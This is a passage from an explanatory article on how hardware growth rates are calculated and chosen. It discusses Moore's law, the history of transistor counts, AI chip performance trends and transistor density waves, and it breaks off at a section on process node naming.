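# Long-run growth rates of supercomputer performance, disk storage density and transistor counts

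## How a hardware growth rate is calculated

A hardware growth rate is a single figure for how fast some measure of computing equipment has improved, usually a percentage per year or the time the measure takes to double. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years (Our World in Data, *What is Moore's Law?*, 2023). Engineers, economists and forecasters have compiled similar figures for the speed of supercomputers, the density of data on magnetic disks and the price of a calculation.

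Two studies of much the same equipment can report very different growth rates without either being wrong. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) estimated that the speed of AI chips grows 62% a year, while the research organisation Epoch AI had estimated 36%. Over ten years, the higher rate means a 124-fold improvement and the lower one a 22-fold improvement. The gap comes from decisions about what to count, which a reader who knows the arithmetic can usually find.

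### Transistors, flop/s and bits per square inch

A transistor is a microscopic on-off switch, and Intel's *The Transistor, Explained* describes a modern chip as essentially a massive collection of them. The transistor count is the number on one chip or in one packaged product. Transistor density is the count divided by the chip's area, usually in square millimetres. A manufacturer can raise the count without raising the density by making a bigger chip.

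Flop/s stands for floating-point operations per second. Floating-point numbers are a computer's version of scientific notation, used to store numbers with a fractional part, and an operation is one addition or multiplication. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from TOP500, the project that ranks the world's 500 fastest computers, specifies that the numbers must be 64 bits (binary digits) long. Its example is an Intel processor that runs at 1.5 billion cycles a second and can complete four operations per cycle, which gives 6 billion flop/s, or 6 gigaflop/s. The prefixes for faster machines are tera- (10^12), peta- (10^15) and exa- (10^18).

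Those 6 gigaflop/s are a theoretical peak. TOP500 compares such a peak to a "speed of light" for the machine, since no program will exceed it, and real programs fall short by varying amounts. The project therefore ranks computers by their measured speed in solving a large system of linear equations. Makers of AI chips mostly quote peaks, often for calculations on numbers of 16 bits or fewer.

The usual measure for disks is areal density, the number of bits per square inch of recording surface. A disk stores data along concentric tracks, so engineers multiply the bits per inch of track by the tracks per inch of radius. The Computer History Museum's *2014*, an entry in its history of storage, gives IBM's 350 RAMAC disk of 1956 as 100 bits per inch times 20 tracks per inch, or 2,000 bits per square inch.

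### Why the charts have a logarithmic axis

Fifty years of data like these are nearly unreadable on a linear axis. If a quantity doubles every two years and the chart is one metre tall with the latest value at the top, the value from ten years earlier sits about 3 centimetres above the bottom, the value from twenty years earlier sits about 1 millimetre above it, and anything older looks like zero.

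On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 takes up as much room as the step from 10 to 100. A straight line therefore means a constant growth rate, as Our World in Data points out about the chart that Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, drew in 1965. A steeper line means faster growth, and a bend means the growth rate has changed. However, a logarithmic axis makes large differences look small. If the metre-high chart is redrawn with one, a factor of two takes up only 4 centimetres, and a machine half as fast as another appears just below it.

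### Growth rate and doubling time

Let x0 be the first value in a series, x1 the last, and n the number of years between them. The annual growth rate is

g = (x1/x0)^(1/n) − 1

A hardware growth rate is the constant yearly percentage increase that would take a series from its first value to its last. Finance writers call it the compound annual growth rate. ACT Wiki's *Compound Annual Growth Rate*, a reference page for corporate treasurers, gives the example of sales that rise from $100 million to $150 million in two years, which is growth of 22.5% a year. Halving the total gain of 50% would give 25%, which is too high because the second year's growth builds on the first year's.

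The doubling time follows from the growth rate:

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With ln 10 in place of ln 2, the same formula gives the years per tenfold increase.

| Growth per year | Doubling time (years) | Years per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.3 | 24.2 |
| 15% | 5.0 | 16.5 |
| 25% | 3.1 | 10.3 |
| 36% | 2.3 | 7.5 |
| 41% | 2.0 | 6.7 |
| 49% | 1.7 | 5.8 |
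| 59% | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 3.3 |

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, lets readers switch between equivalent forms of a growth rate. It gives the growth in AI chip performance per dollar since 2023 as 1.49 times a year, a doubling every 1.7 years, or 0.17 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. All three figures correspond to the 49% row of the table.

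Dividing 70 by the annual percentage growth rate gives a good estimate of doubling time at typical interest rates, but not at the higher growth rates of hardware. At 60% a year, it gives 1.2 years, when the right answer is 1.5. Small differences in doubling time are also easy to underestimate. A quantity that doubles every two years grows 32-fold in a decade, while one that doubles every eighteen months grows about 100-fold.

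### Two endpoints or a fitted line

The formula for g needs only two values, and the endpoint method applies it directly to the first and last values of a series. The alternative, log-linear regression, takes the logarithm of every value, fits a straight line through the results, and converts the line's slope into a yearly rate. The following invented series, for the speed of a country's fastest computer in teraflop/s, shows how far the two methods' results can differ.

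| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (invented) | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 160 |

The speed grew 16-fold in six years, which is 59% a year by the endpoint method. The regression method fits a line through the natural logarithms of the speeds, and the best-fitting line has a slope b of 0.421. The annual growth rate is e^b − 1, or 52%. *Calculation methods*, from the United Nations trade and development body UNCTAD, gives the same formula.

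If the compiler had published a year earlier, before the big machine of year 6, the endpoint method would have given 32% and the regression 37%. That one machine adds 27 percentage points to the endpoint rate and 15 to the regression rate.

Regression softens the influence of the last value but does not remove it, and the formula for the slope shows why:

b = Σ (t − t̄) ln x_t / Σ (t − t̄)²

Here t is the year, t̄ the middle of the period and x_t the value in year t. The formula weights each logarithm in proportion to its year's distance from the middle. In the invented series, the weights run from −3 for year 0 to +3 for year 6, with zero for year 3. An outlier at either end still tilts the line, but less than it would if the rate were calculated from only the first and last values.

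The World Bank's *Methodologies* uses regression only for series long enough to support it. It also notes a weakness of each method: an endpoint rate ignores the values in between, and a regression rate may not match the actual growth between any two dates. The scatter of the points around the regression line gives some idea of the uncertainty, which two endpoints cannot.

The choice between regression and the endpoint method depends on whether departures from the trend are temporary or permanent. An ordinary regression treats them as temporary, so after an unusually good or bad year, the next value should return towards the same line. Farmer and Lafond (2015), who studied the costs of 53 technologies in *How predictable is technological progress?*, prefer a random walk with drift, in which departures are permanent and growth continues from wherever the series now stands. If that model is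 right, the natural estimate of the trend is the average yearly change in the logarithm. The intermediate values cancel in that average, leaving the last logarithm minus the first, divided by the number of years, which is the endpoint method.

Neither the endpoint method nor regression helps much when the growth rate has changed. Suppose a quantity grows by 60% a year for ten years and then by 15% a year for ten more. It rises 110-fold in the first decade and about 4-fold in the second, or 445-fold in all. The endpoint method gives 445^(1/20) − 1, or about 36% a year, although the quantity did not grow by 36% in any year. Regression on the yearly values gives the same answer because the two phases are equally long, so agreement between the methods does not show that growth was steady. A forecaster who extended the average for another decade would expect a 21-fold gain, but growth at the recent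 rate would produce a 4-fold one.

The ACT Wiki warns that the result of its growth formula is "not evidence about any other periods, particularly not future periods". Farmer and Lafond find that breaks in trend do occur, but are not so large and frequent that forecasting is hopeless. On either view, a growth rate is of little use without the dates it covers.

### What the compiler decides

Calculating a growth rate requires first building a data series, and the choice of unit alone can change the rate severalfold. Del Sozzo and colleagues collected data on 102 datacenter GPUs from NVIDIA, the dominant maker of these highly parallel chips, which do most of the world's AI calculation. Between 2007 and 2025, the chips' peak speed grew by 62% a year for 16-bit numbers, 51% for 32-bit numbers, and between 20% and 40% for 64-bit numbers, depending on how much circuitry a chip devotes to 64-bit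 calculation.

Changing the unit partway through has an even larger effect. "Huang's law", named after NVIDIA's chief executive, compares a 2016 chip at 19 teraflop/s with a 2024 chip at 20,000, a growth rate of about 138% a year. But the first figure is for 16-bit numbers and the second is for 4-bit numbers, and the second also assumes that the chip can skip half of the work because many of the values are zero. Halving the length of the numbers usually doubles the speed, so the two halvings and the skipping together account for a factor of eight. Without that factor, the growth rate is roughly 84% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues add that forecasters cannot count on further shortening, since there are few bits left to remove.

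Anyone calculating a growth rate must also choose whether to follow the best product or the typical one. A tutorial from NumPy, a software library for numerical work, fits a regression line to 179 transistor counts from 1971 to 2019. The chips from 2017 range from 250 million to 19.2 billion transistors, and the fitted line passes close to their mean of about 7 billion. A line that starts from Intel's 4004 chip of 1971 and doubles every two years has almost the same slope but ends up near the largest chip.

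A frontier series records only the best product of each year, and both its level and its growth rate can differ from those of a series covering all products. Among the NVIDIA chips, the 16-bit speed of each year's best chip grew by 68.7% a year, compared with 62.3% for all chips. Launch prices differed more, rising by 22.7% a year for the best chips and 14.8% for all chips, so speed per dollar improved more slowly for the best chips.

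Researchers can also weight products by their sales. Epoch AI's series on chip performance per dollar weights each chip by its share of each quarter's spending. At the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on chips bought well under half as much performance as a dollar spent on Google's best-value chip, because most of the money went to NVIDIA, whose margins are higher.

Selection also explains most of the gap between 62% and 36%. The 36% figure is based on 170 devices of many makes and types, some of them rare. It excludes tensor cores, the specialised circuits for multiplying matrices that NVIDIA introduced in 2017, which Epoch AI analysed separately. Del Sozzo and colleagues measure each chip by its fastest circuits of any kind. Their 62% figure is the better guide to what a buyer of the standard AI chip has gained, but it includes a one-time, roughly tenfold increase from the introduction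 of 16-bit hardware and tensor cores.

A machine has several dates that a data series could use. Seagate demonstrated a density of one terabit (10^12 bits) per square inch in March 2012, and the Computer History Museum dates the first product at that density to April 2014. Chips have a similar gap between sale and use, and Epoch AI counts them when sold, although some are not yet running. A constant delay doesn't affect the growth rate, because it shifts every date by the same amount, but mixing the two kinds of date can distort it. If a ten-year series that really grows by 40% a year begins with a shipped product and ends with a laboratory result two years ahead of the market, the growth rate calculated from its endpoints is 50% a year.

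The calculated growth rate depends on the first and last years of the series, even when every date is right. Epoch AI's estimate that performance per dollar grew 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%) comes from a regression over the twelve quarters from 2023 to 2025. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, after which performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to a new generation of NVIDIA chips. A series that started or ended in mid-2024 would therefore have given a very different rate.

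The last decision is whether to adjust for price. Per dollar of launch price, the 62% growth in 16-bit speed on NVIDIA's chips falls to 41%. Prices grew 15%, and dividing the two growth factors (1.62/1.15) gives about 1.41. The match is less exact than it looks, because NVIDIA rarely publishes an official price, and Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave about a third of the chips out of this calculation. They also made no correction for inflation. When prices in general are rising, that correction raises the growth rate, because it makes older chips more expensive in today's money. It raises the rate for Epoch AI's series from 45% to 49% a year.

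## Moore's 1965 and 1975 charts of components per chip

In 1965 *Electronics* magazine asked Gordon Moore, then research director of the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, to predict the next ten years of the semiconductor industry. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, made an argument about cost that included the doubling later named after him. In a 1997 interview, Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*, he recalled that most chips had until then gone into expensive machines such as missiles, and that he had wanted to show that chips would become the cheapest way to build electronics.

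Moore counted components, meaning transistors, resistors, diodes and capacitors. Later series include only transistors, largely because the MOS (metal-oxide-semiconductor) circuits that became dominant in the 1970s did not need resistors (Laws 2019, *Madeleine Moment Connects Moore's Law Artifacts*).

### Why there is a cheapest size of chip

A simple chip with twenty components costs about as much to make as one with ten, because both use much the same piece of silicon and package. Doubling the number of components therefore nearly halves the cost per component.

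Defects work in the other direction. Flaws land at random on the silicon wafer from which a manufacturer cuts its chips, and one flaw in the wrong place ruins a whole chip. The more components a chip has, the more likely it is that a flaw hits one of them. The price of the working chips has to cover the ruined ones, so

cost per component = C / (n × Y)

where C is the cost of making one chip, n the number of components on it and Y the yield, the share of chips that work. The following invented figures assume that a chip costs $10 to make, whatever its size. Flaws strike at random, at first one for every 50 components on average (so that Y = e^(−n/50)) and later one for every 100.

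| Components per chip | Yield at first | Cost per component at first | Yield later | Cost per component later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | $1.22 | 90% | $1.11 |
| 50 | 37% | $0.54 | 61% | $0.33 |
| 100 | 14% | $0.74 | 37% | $0.27 |
| 200 | 2% | $2.73 | 14% | $0.37 |

At first, the cost per component is lowest on a chip with 50 components. A manufacturer could make a chip with 200, but each component would cost five times as much. When the flaw rate halves, the lowest cost per component also halves, and the chip that achieves it has 100 components.

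Moore's 1965 forecast was for the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest, not the most that a chip could hold. He put this number at 50 in 1965 and expected it to be about 1,000 in 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much.

### Five data points

Those cost curves were estimates, but the article's famous second chart plots real products. Moore (1995) explains in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* that he used the most complex chips on the market as a stand-in for the cheapest size, because costs rise so steeply beyond that size that those chips could not be much bigger. In practice, the chart was a short series of the most complex chips available.

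The 1965 chart has five points, and for half a century nobody outside Fairchild knew which products they represented. Laws identified the likely products from a 1967 photograph of chips that a colleague, Harry Sello, had assembled for one of Moore's talks, and from a handwritten note by Moore that names them. EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices* describes each one. The 1959 device is a single transistor, and the others are Fairchild logic chips.

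| Year | 1959 | 1962 | 1963 | 1964 | 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | 1 | 7 | 18 | 34 | 58 |
| Exact doubling every year from 1 | 1 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |

Every point is within 13% of exact annual doubling. The endpoint method gives growth of 97% a year and regression gives 100%. The first point is a single transistor rather than an integrated circuit, but excluding it only changes the regression rate to 101%.

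The data are weaker than this close fit suggests. All five devices came from one company. The photograph shows a chip with 33 components for 1963, and Laws inferred the figure of 18 from the height of the point on the chart, so that point does not independently confirm the fit. The last date is also somewhat uncertain. Mollick (2006), a history of Moore's law, reports that the final point was a product still in development, while EEJournal dates the chip to 1965 or late 1964. Moving the point one year later would lower the endpoint rate from 97% to 79%.

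Moore extended the line another ten years, to 1975. Ten doublings from 64 components give 65,536, which he rounded to 65,000. He calculated that these would fit in a quarter of a square inch, since existing methods already allowed 250,000 components per square inch. He also saw no fundamental obstacle to high yields, though achieving them would take engineering work.

Moore did not intend the line to be very precise. It passes through about 2,000 components in 1970, twice the figure he derived from cost curves in the same article. He told Scientific American that precision "wasn't even important for the argument", since any large increase would have made his case that chips were the way to make electronics cheap.

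### The 1975 revision

Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, presented an updated chart at a conference of electronics engineers. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, plotted some of the most complex logic and memory chips on the market, which now included MOS chips as well as the older bipolar type. He no longer included the cost curves. Mollick sees this as a change in the law from a claim about economics to one about technology.

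The highest point was a 16,384-bit memory chip, a charge-coupled device (CCD), which stores data as packets of charge and passes them from one electrode to the next. Moore counted it as 32,000 components, or two per bit. He had predicted 65,000, and in a talk held by the Science History Institute he said he was right to within a factor of two. Growth from 58 components to 32,768 in ten years is a doubling every 13 months instead of every 12.

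The updated chart shows no chips between 1965 and 1968. Mollick explains the gap with a 1979 paper in which Moore wrote that it was hard to identify products from those years that came close to the potential limit. Mollick concludes that chips from the missing years would have fallen below the line. But Sello's photograph includes a 1966 chip with 125 components and a 1967 chip with about 264, close to the 128 and 256 that annual doubling from 1959 predicts. Sello had picked the chips to illustrate the trend, though, and a sample of everything on sale would probably have looked much less regular.

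Moore then attributed the growth since 1959 to three sources. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area as manufacturers reduced the density of defects. Lines had narrowed from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 in 1975. A component's area shrinks with the square of its width, and Moore's fitted trend for 1959 to 1975 gives a 32-fold gain in density from finer lines. Together, these two changes account for a 640-fold increase. He attributed the rest to "circuit and device cleverness", such as wasting less of the chip's surface on wiring and on the gaps that isolate components from one another.

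| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Factor | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 |
| Finer lines | 32 | 5.0 |
| Cleverer design | about 100 | 6.7 |
| Total | about 65,000 | 16.0 |

Cleverness is the largest of these contributions, but Moore inferred it by dividing the total increase by 640 rather than measuring it. He used 65,000 for the total, the figure implied by annual doubling, although his most complex chip had only half that many components. The actual count gives a factor of about 50 for cleverness.

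The breakdown gave Moore a reason to expect slower growth. In a CCD memory the working parts already sit side by side, with no contacts inside the array and almost no wasted space. He thought that cleverness in design could add at most another factor of four, but he saw no reason for chips to stop growing or lines to stop shrinking. Without cleverness, the other factors in the table account for 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one about every 21 months. Moore rounded this to a doubling every two years and expected growth to slow to that rate by the end of the decade.

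Moore later explained his mistake about the delay. He knew that Intel was almost ready to announce a CCD memory four times larger and was developing an even larger one. These would have kept the industry on the old trend line for a few more years. Then engineers discovered that alpha particles from a chip's packaging could corrupt stored bits. CCDs were especially sensitive to them, and the new memories never went on sale.

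Growth therefore slowed at once. In 1975 Moore had forecast several million components per chip within ten years, but doubling every two years from 32,768 gives about one million. His inside knowledge of Intel's plans had made the forecast less accurate. Twenty years later, he found that the most complex chips had followed the rate he had calculated, which was a little faster than the doubling every two years he had announced.

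### Where "18 months" came from

Many accounts of Moore's law give a doubling time of 18 months. The figure comes from David House, an Intel executive, who reasoned that if the number of transistors doubled every two years and each transistor also became faster, a chip's performance would double in about 18 months.

If performance is proportional to both the number of transistors and their speed, then for performance to double every 18 months while transistor counts double every 24 months, speed needs to grow only 12% a year (1.587/1.414 = 1.12).

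Moore told Scientific American, "I never said 18 months". He did accept, in Semiconductor Digest's undated interview *Moore's Law extended*, that "for a while we were doubling every 18 months" in transistors per chip. He said this was because growth had not slowed quite as quickly as he expected.

Applied over twenty years, the three doubling times quoted for Moore's law give these increases:

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Increase over 20 years |
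|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 100% | 1,048,576-fold |
| 18 months | 59% | about 10,300-fold |
| 24 months | 41% | 1,024-fold |

If a transistor count doubles every two years, a forecast based on House's figure will be too high by a factor of ten after two decades.

### A forecast that became a target

Moore did not think anyone paid much attention to his 1975 forecast at the time. Mollick credits much of its later fame to two articles published in 1977 by Robert Noyce, who co-founded Intel with Moore. Noyce reprinted the 1975 chart but dropped the word "complex" from its title, so readers could easily mistake its selection of the most advanced chips for a record of chips in general. In the following years, chip makers settled on similar products and manufacturing methods, foreign competition increased, and companies began to build their production schedules around the trend.

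By 1997 Moore called the trend, in one respect, "a self-fulfilling prophecy". Companies knew that they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive, so they put in the effort. His example was memory chips, whose capacity went from 1 megabit to 4, 16 and 64. Once Japanese manufacturers had seen the pattern, they knew what the industry would build next. The Semiconductor Industry Association drew up road maps for staying on the curve, and each company tried to get ahead of it. Intel's *Press Kit* on the subject now calls the trend "a motivating objective, a target".

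This weakens the later data as evidence of a natural rate of progress. If ten companies work to the same road map and bring out similar chips in the same year, those chips are not ten independent observations. Planning can also keep the line straight as the work becomes harder if companies spend more, and they did. Moore recalled that a piece of manufacturing equipment cost about $12,000 when Intel began in 1968, and in 1995 he expected the price to reach $12 million within a couple of years. That is growth of roughly 27% a year, for machines that processed no more wafers per hour.

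A target could also hold progress back. Friedman and Hanbicki (2021) argue in *Prolegomena To Any Future Device Physics* that the industry achieves no more than the curve predicts because it does not aim for more, and that the focus on transistor density discourages other ways of improving computers. They offer little evidence of how much faster progress would otherwise have been, and Moore's account of companies racing to beat the road map suggests that it was not a strict limit.

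Planning cannot fully explain the growth, however, because the growth up to 1975 came before the industry had adopted any such target. When Moore checked his breakdown in 1995, the density gain from finer lines had stayed on almost the same exponential for 35 years, including the years before anyone was planning around it. The CCD memories also show that a planned product may still fail for physical reasons. Most likely, the technology made a certain rate possible and the industry then paid more and more to maintain it.

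Moore expected money to become the limit. At the trend of the time, semiconductor sales would have risen from 0.1% of world output in 1986 to 1% by about 2005 and 10% by about 2025. He said a share much above 1% would surprise him, and he doubted that revenue could keep up for long with the cost of new factories.

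## Transistor counts and density from 1971 to today

Moore's charts mixed logic chips with memory chips. The best-known later series counts transistors on microprocessors, each of which puts a computer's central processor on a single chip. Intel introduced the first microprocessor, the 4004, in November 1971. *CPU DB* (Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, 2012) lists it with 2,300 transistors. The microprocessor series ends fifty years later at 58.2 billion transistors.

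Karl Rupp, a computational scientist at TU Wien, compiled the data, and Our World in Data's *Moore's law* (2023) republishes them as an interactive chart.

### Where the values come from

Rupp started with a popular plot of microprocessor trends by Mark Horowitz and five other researchers, which stopped in 2010. Rupp extracted the values with g3data, a program that converts points on a chart into numbers, and added newer server processors from AMD, Intel and IBM. The conversion probably explains why the series starts at 2,308 transistors instead of 2,300. Over fifty years, even a 20% error in the first value would change the doubling time by only about a week.

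The collection is small and depends on what companies choose to publish. Geerolf's online copy, *Microprocessor Trend Data*, has 100 transistor counts, or about two a year. Rupp noted in 2018, in *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data*, that Intel no longer released transistor counts. The highest count that any processor maker had disclosed by then was 19 billion, for AMD's Epyc server processor.

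When Rupp has several processors for one year, Our World in Data shows only the one with the most transistors, so the series tracks the frontier, not the average. It also doesn't measure density, because Rupp's data include no chip areas. Yet Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* calls both 2,308 and 58.2 billion "average" counts, and the site's longer article calls the series both an average and a "transistor density". The gap between the maximum and the average can be large. In the NumPy tutorial's data for 2017, the largest chip has nearly three times as many transistors as the mean.

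The published doubling time comes from the endpoint method:

58.2 billion / 2,308 ≈ 25.2 million ≈ 2^24.6

50 years / 24.6 doublings ≈ 2.03 years per doubling

This is growth of 41% a year, almost exactly the rate that Moore announced in 1975.

### The chip at the end of the series

The 2021 count matches AMD's Instinct MI250X, which the hardware database TechPowerUp lists with 58.2 billion transistors and a launch date of 8 November 2021. The MI250X is a graphics processor (GPU) for supercomputers and AI, so the series ends with a different class of product from the one it began with.

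It also consists of two dies. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and a package is the housing that connects one or more dies to the rest of the computer. Tom's Hardware's *AMD's Instinct MI250X OAM Card Pictured* reports that each die has 29.1 billion transistors. Two AMD engineers, Smith and James (2022), call the product the "First Multi-die GPU" in *AMD Instinct MI200 Series Accelerator and Node Architectures*.

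There is a good case for counting it as two chips. According to AMD's own white paper, each die appears as a separate GPU within a shared memory system. Moving data between the dies is also much slower than moving it within one, according to AnandTech. The link between them carries up to 400 gigabytes a second, a quarter of the rate at which each die can read its own memory.

The series included multi-die packages before it included GPUs. AMD's 2017 Epyc has four dies with 4.8 billion transistors each. In his 2018 update, Rupp mentioned a GPU only for comparison, an NVIDIA chip with 15 billion transistors on one die. *50 Billion Transistors in 50 Years* (Jani, 2021) also runs from the 4004 to a GPU, NVIDIA's A100.

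Different choices of final chip have surprisingly little effect on the result:

| Final chip | Transistors (billion) | Doubling time since 1971 (years) |
|---|---|---|
| AMD MI250X, 2021 (GPU, two dies) | 58.2 | 2.03 |
| Apple M1 Max, 2021 (processor with built-in graphics, one die) | 57 | 2.04 |
| One die of the MI250X, 2021 | 29.1 | 2.12 |
| AMD Epyc, 2017 (processor, four dies) | 19.2 | 2.00 |

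A factor of two in the final count is only one doubling out of nearly 25, so the fifty-year growth rate is a poor guide to recent progress. Between the Epyc and the MI250X, the highest count grew by 32% a year, doubling every two and a half years, even though the series had moved to a type of chip with more transistors.

### Separate rates for processors and memory

*Transistor Count Trends Continue to Track with Moore's Law* (2020), by the market research firm IC Insights, gives separate growth rates for different types of chip. The doubling times in this table follow from those rates.

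| Product | Earlier growth per year | Later growth per year | Later doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM (a computer's main memory) | 45%, to the early 2000s | 20%, to 2016 | 3.8 |
| Flash memory | 55–60%, to about 2012 | 30–35% | 2.3–2.6 |
| Intel PC processors | 40%, to 2010 | about 20% | 3.8 |
| Intel server processors | paused in the mid- to late 2000s | 25% | 3.1 |
| Apple phone and tablet processors | – | 43%, from 2013 | 1.9 |

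IC Insights concluded that Moore's law still held for the industry as a whole, but of the five product lines in the table, only Apple's was still doubling at least every two years. A combined chart can stay on the old trend line while each established product falls behind it if a newer type of chip keeps taking the lead, as GPUs have since about 2020.

Transistor counts in Apple's chips have grown more slowly too. The 43% rate covers the period up to the A13 of 2019, which has 8.5 billion transistors. The A17 of 2023 has 19 billion, so the count grew 22% a year between the two chips.

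The flash figures are in bits, so they need a further correction to give transistor counts. DRAM uses one transistor per bit, but a flash transistor can store several bits by holding different amounts of charge. The largest flash chip in the IC Insights report stores 1.33 terabits at four bits per transistor, so it has about 330 billion transistors. Part of the growth in flash capacity came from storing more bits in each transistor.

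### Die, package, wafer and rack

NVIDIA's leading chip of 2026, the Rubin GPU, has 336 billion transistors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* describes it as a dual-die design. NVIDIA's new central processor, Vera, has 227 billion transistors, according to the technology site Wccftech. Mujtaba (2025) reports in *AMD's Instinct MI350 GPU Is A AI-Hardware Powerhouse* that the MI350, AMD's leading GPU of 2025, has 185 billion.

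The doubling time from the 4004 to Rubin would still be 2.03 years. If the series included only central processors and ended with Vera, the doubling time would be 2.07 years.

But NVIDIA has also advertised a product with six trillion transistors. PC Gamer explains that this "superchip" is three packages, one Vera and two Rubins. Without their memory, the three total only 0.9 trillion transistors. The rest are in the 288 gigabytes of DRAM in each Rubin package. Wccftech puts this DRAM at another 2.5 trillion transistors per package, about what one transistor per bit would give.

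| Unit | Transistors |
|---|---|
| One main die of a Rubin GPU | at most 168 billion |
| Rubin GPU | 336 billion |
| Rubin GPU with its memory | about 2.8 trillion |
| Superchip, with the GPUs' memory | about 5.9 trillion |
| NVL72 rack | 220 trillion |

A rack has about 1,300 times as many transistors as one of its largest dies. Switching from counting per die to counting per rack therefore adds more than ten doublings, as much as twenty years of Moore's law. NVIDIA now treats the whole data center as "the unit of compute". A series that changes units in this way no longer measures progress in making chips, though the larger unit may be reasonable for selling computers.

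The startup Cerebras makes the largest single chip by not cutting up the wafer. Its Wafer-Scale Engine covers 46,225 square millimetres, and spare circuits replace defective ones, which would ruin an ordinary chip of that size. It had 1.2 trillion transistors in 2019, 2.6 trillion in 2020 and 4 trillion in 2024. The doubling time from the 4004 to the 2019 version would be 1.66 years.

Other manufacturers join several dies because a single die cannot get much bigger. The machines that print circuits on silicon expose at most 26 by 33 millimetres (858 square millimetres) at a time, and NVIDIA's largest dies have been close to this limit for years. In 1975, Moore identified bigger chips as one source of growth. For the largest dies, this source has now run out, and packages with several dies have replaced it.

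| NVIDIA GPU | Year | Main dies | Billion transistors per package | Billion transistors per main die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 1 | 54 | 54 |
| H100 | 2022 | 1 | 80 | 80 |
| Blackwell | 2024 | 2 | 208 | 104 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 2 | 336 | at most 168 |

Between 2020 and 2026, the transistor count per package grew by 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years. The count per die grew by at most 21% a year, taking at least 3.7 years to double. The count per package grew faster only because packages gained a second die.

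### Six waves of density

In *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (2021), Burg and Ausubel studied transistor density instead of transistor count, to separate the shrinking of transistors from the growth of chips. They used the densest product of each year from 1959 to 2013, taking Fairchild chips for the early years and Intel processors after that. These two companies offer the longest public record. It ends because Intel stopped reporting transistor counts and die sizes in 2014, although IC Insights dates the end of Intel's transistor counts to 2017.

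In these data, the transistor count doubled every 14 months at first and every 25 months later, while chip area doubled every 8.3 years, or about 100 months. Subtracting the area's doublings per month from the count's gives those of density:

1/25 − 1/100 = 0.03 doublings per month, or one every 33 months

Burg and Ausubel fitted density directly and found the same doubling time of 33 months for the years from 1973, and 17 months for the years before. After 1973, density grew by about 29% a year and the transistor count by 39%, so roughly a quarter of the doublings in the count came from larger chips.

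The two-speed exponential did not fit well. Every value since 1999 was above the line, and errors that stay on one side for so long suggest that the curve has the wrong shape. Burg and Ausubel therefore tried S-curves, in which growth starts out exponential and then levels off at a ceiling:

T(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − τ)))

Here T is the density, K the ceiling, τ the year in which density reaches half the ceiling, and r the initial growth rate. Density takes ln 81 / r years to rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. When a new technology starts a new S-curve on top of the old one, the sum of the curves looks like a staircase on a logarithmic axis.

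Two S-curves, centred on 1979 and 2008, fitted the data better than the exponential, and six fitted better still. Burg and Ausubel compared the models using the corrected Akaike information criterion, a score that penalises each extra parameter and is lower for better models. The score was −26 for the exponential, −40 for two S-curves and −46 for six.

| Wave | Midpoint | Years from 10% to 90% | Ceiling (transistors per mm²) |
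|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1966 | 6.1 | 18 |
| B | 1972 | 5.5 | 350 |
| C | 1980 | 7.5 | 2,800 |
| D | 1991 | 5.3 | 31,000 |
| E | 1999 | 4.9 | 680,000 |
| F | 2008 | 9.5 | about 9 million |

The paper gives the logarithm of the last ceiling as 9.95, with a confidence interval of 6.9 to 7.0. The table uses 6.95 on the assumption that 9.95, which would mean 9 billion transistors per square millimetre, is a misprint.

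Burg and Ausubel describe each wave as at least a tenfold rise in about six years, followed by at least three years with almost no growth. (The ceilings actually rise by factors of 8 to 22.) On this account, transistors shrank quickly during only about two-thirds of their history. Burg and Ausubel think this makes economic sense, since companies need time to earn money from one technology before paying for the next, more expensive one.

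They also suggest a technology behind most of the waves, such as the silicon-gate transistor for wave C and deep-ultraviolet lithography for wave F. Some of these links are loose. For example, they link wave E to Intel's 80486 processor of 1989, but in their own fit that wave had barely begun before 1996.

The evidence for uneven growth is stronger than the evidence for exactly six waves. Fitting six S-curves requires 18 parameters, and the series has at most 55 yearly values. The search procedure also looked for fast growth followed by at least four consecutive years of nearly level values, so the finding that each wave ends in a pause is partly built into the method. In a series that follows one company, that company's delays will also look like pauses in the technology.

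This last problem affected their forecast. In 2021 they wrote that another wave was due and that density might level off for good after one or two more. But if Apple's phone processors are a guide, a wave was already nearly over. The A7 of 2013 had 9.8 million transistors per square millimetre, about as many as Intel's best chips at the time, and the A14 of 2020 had 134 million, a 14-fold rise in seven years. Growth then slowed to 11% a year until 2023. This looks much like a seventh wave, but it happened at Apple's suppliers while Intel struggled with a manufacturing process that arrived years late.

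### Why a 3 nm process has nothing 3 nm long

Manufacturers name each generation of their production process after a length. This was once roughly the width of the narrowest line the process could print, which was 10 micrometres for the 4004. Each new generation shrank lengths to about 0.7 of their previous value. This cut the area of each transistor to about half (0.7 squared), so density roughly doubled. The names shrank by the same ratio, from 90 nanometres to 65, 45, 32 and 22.

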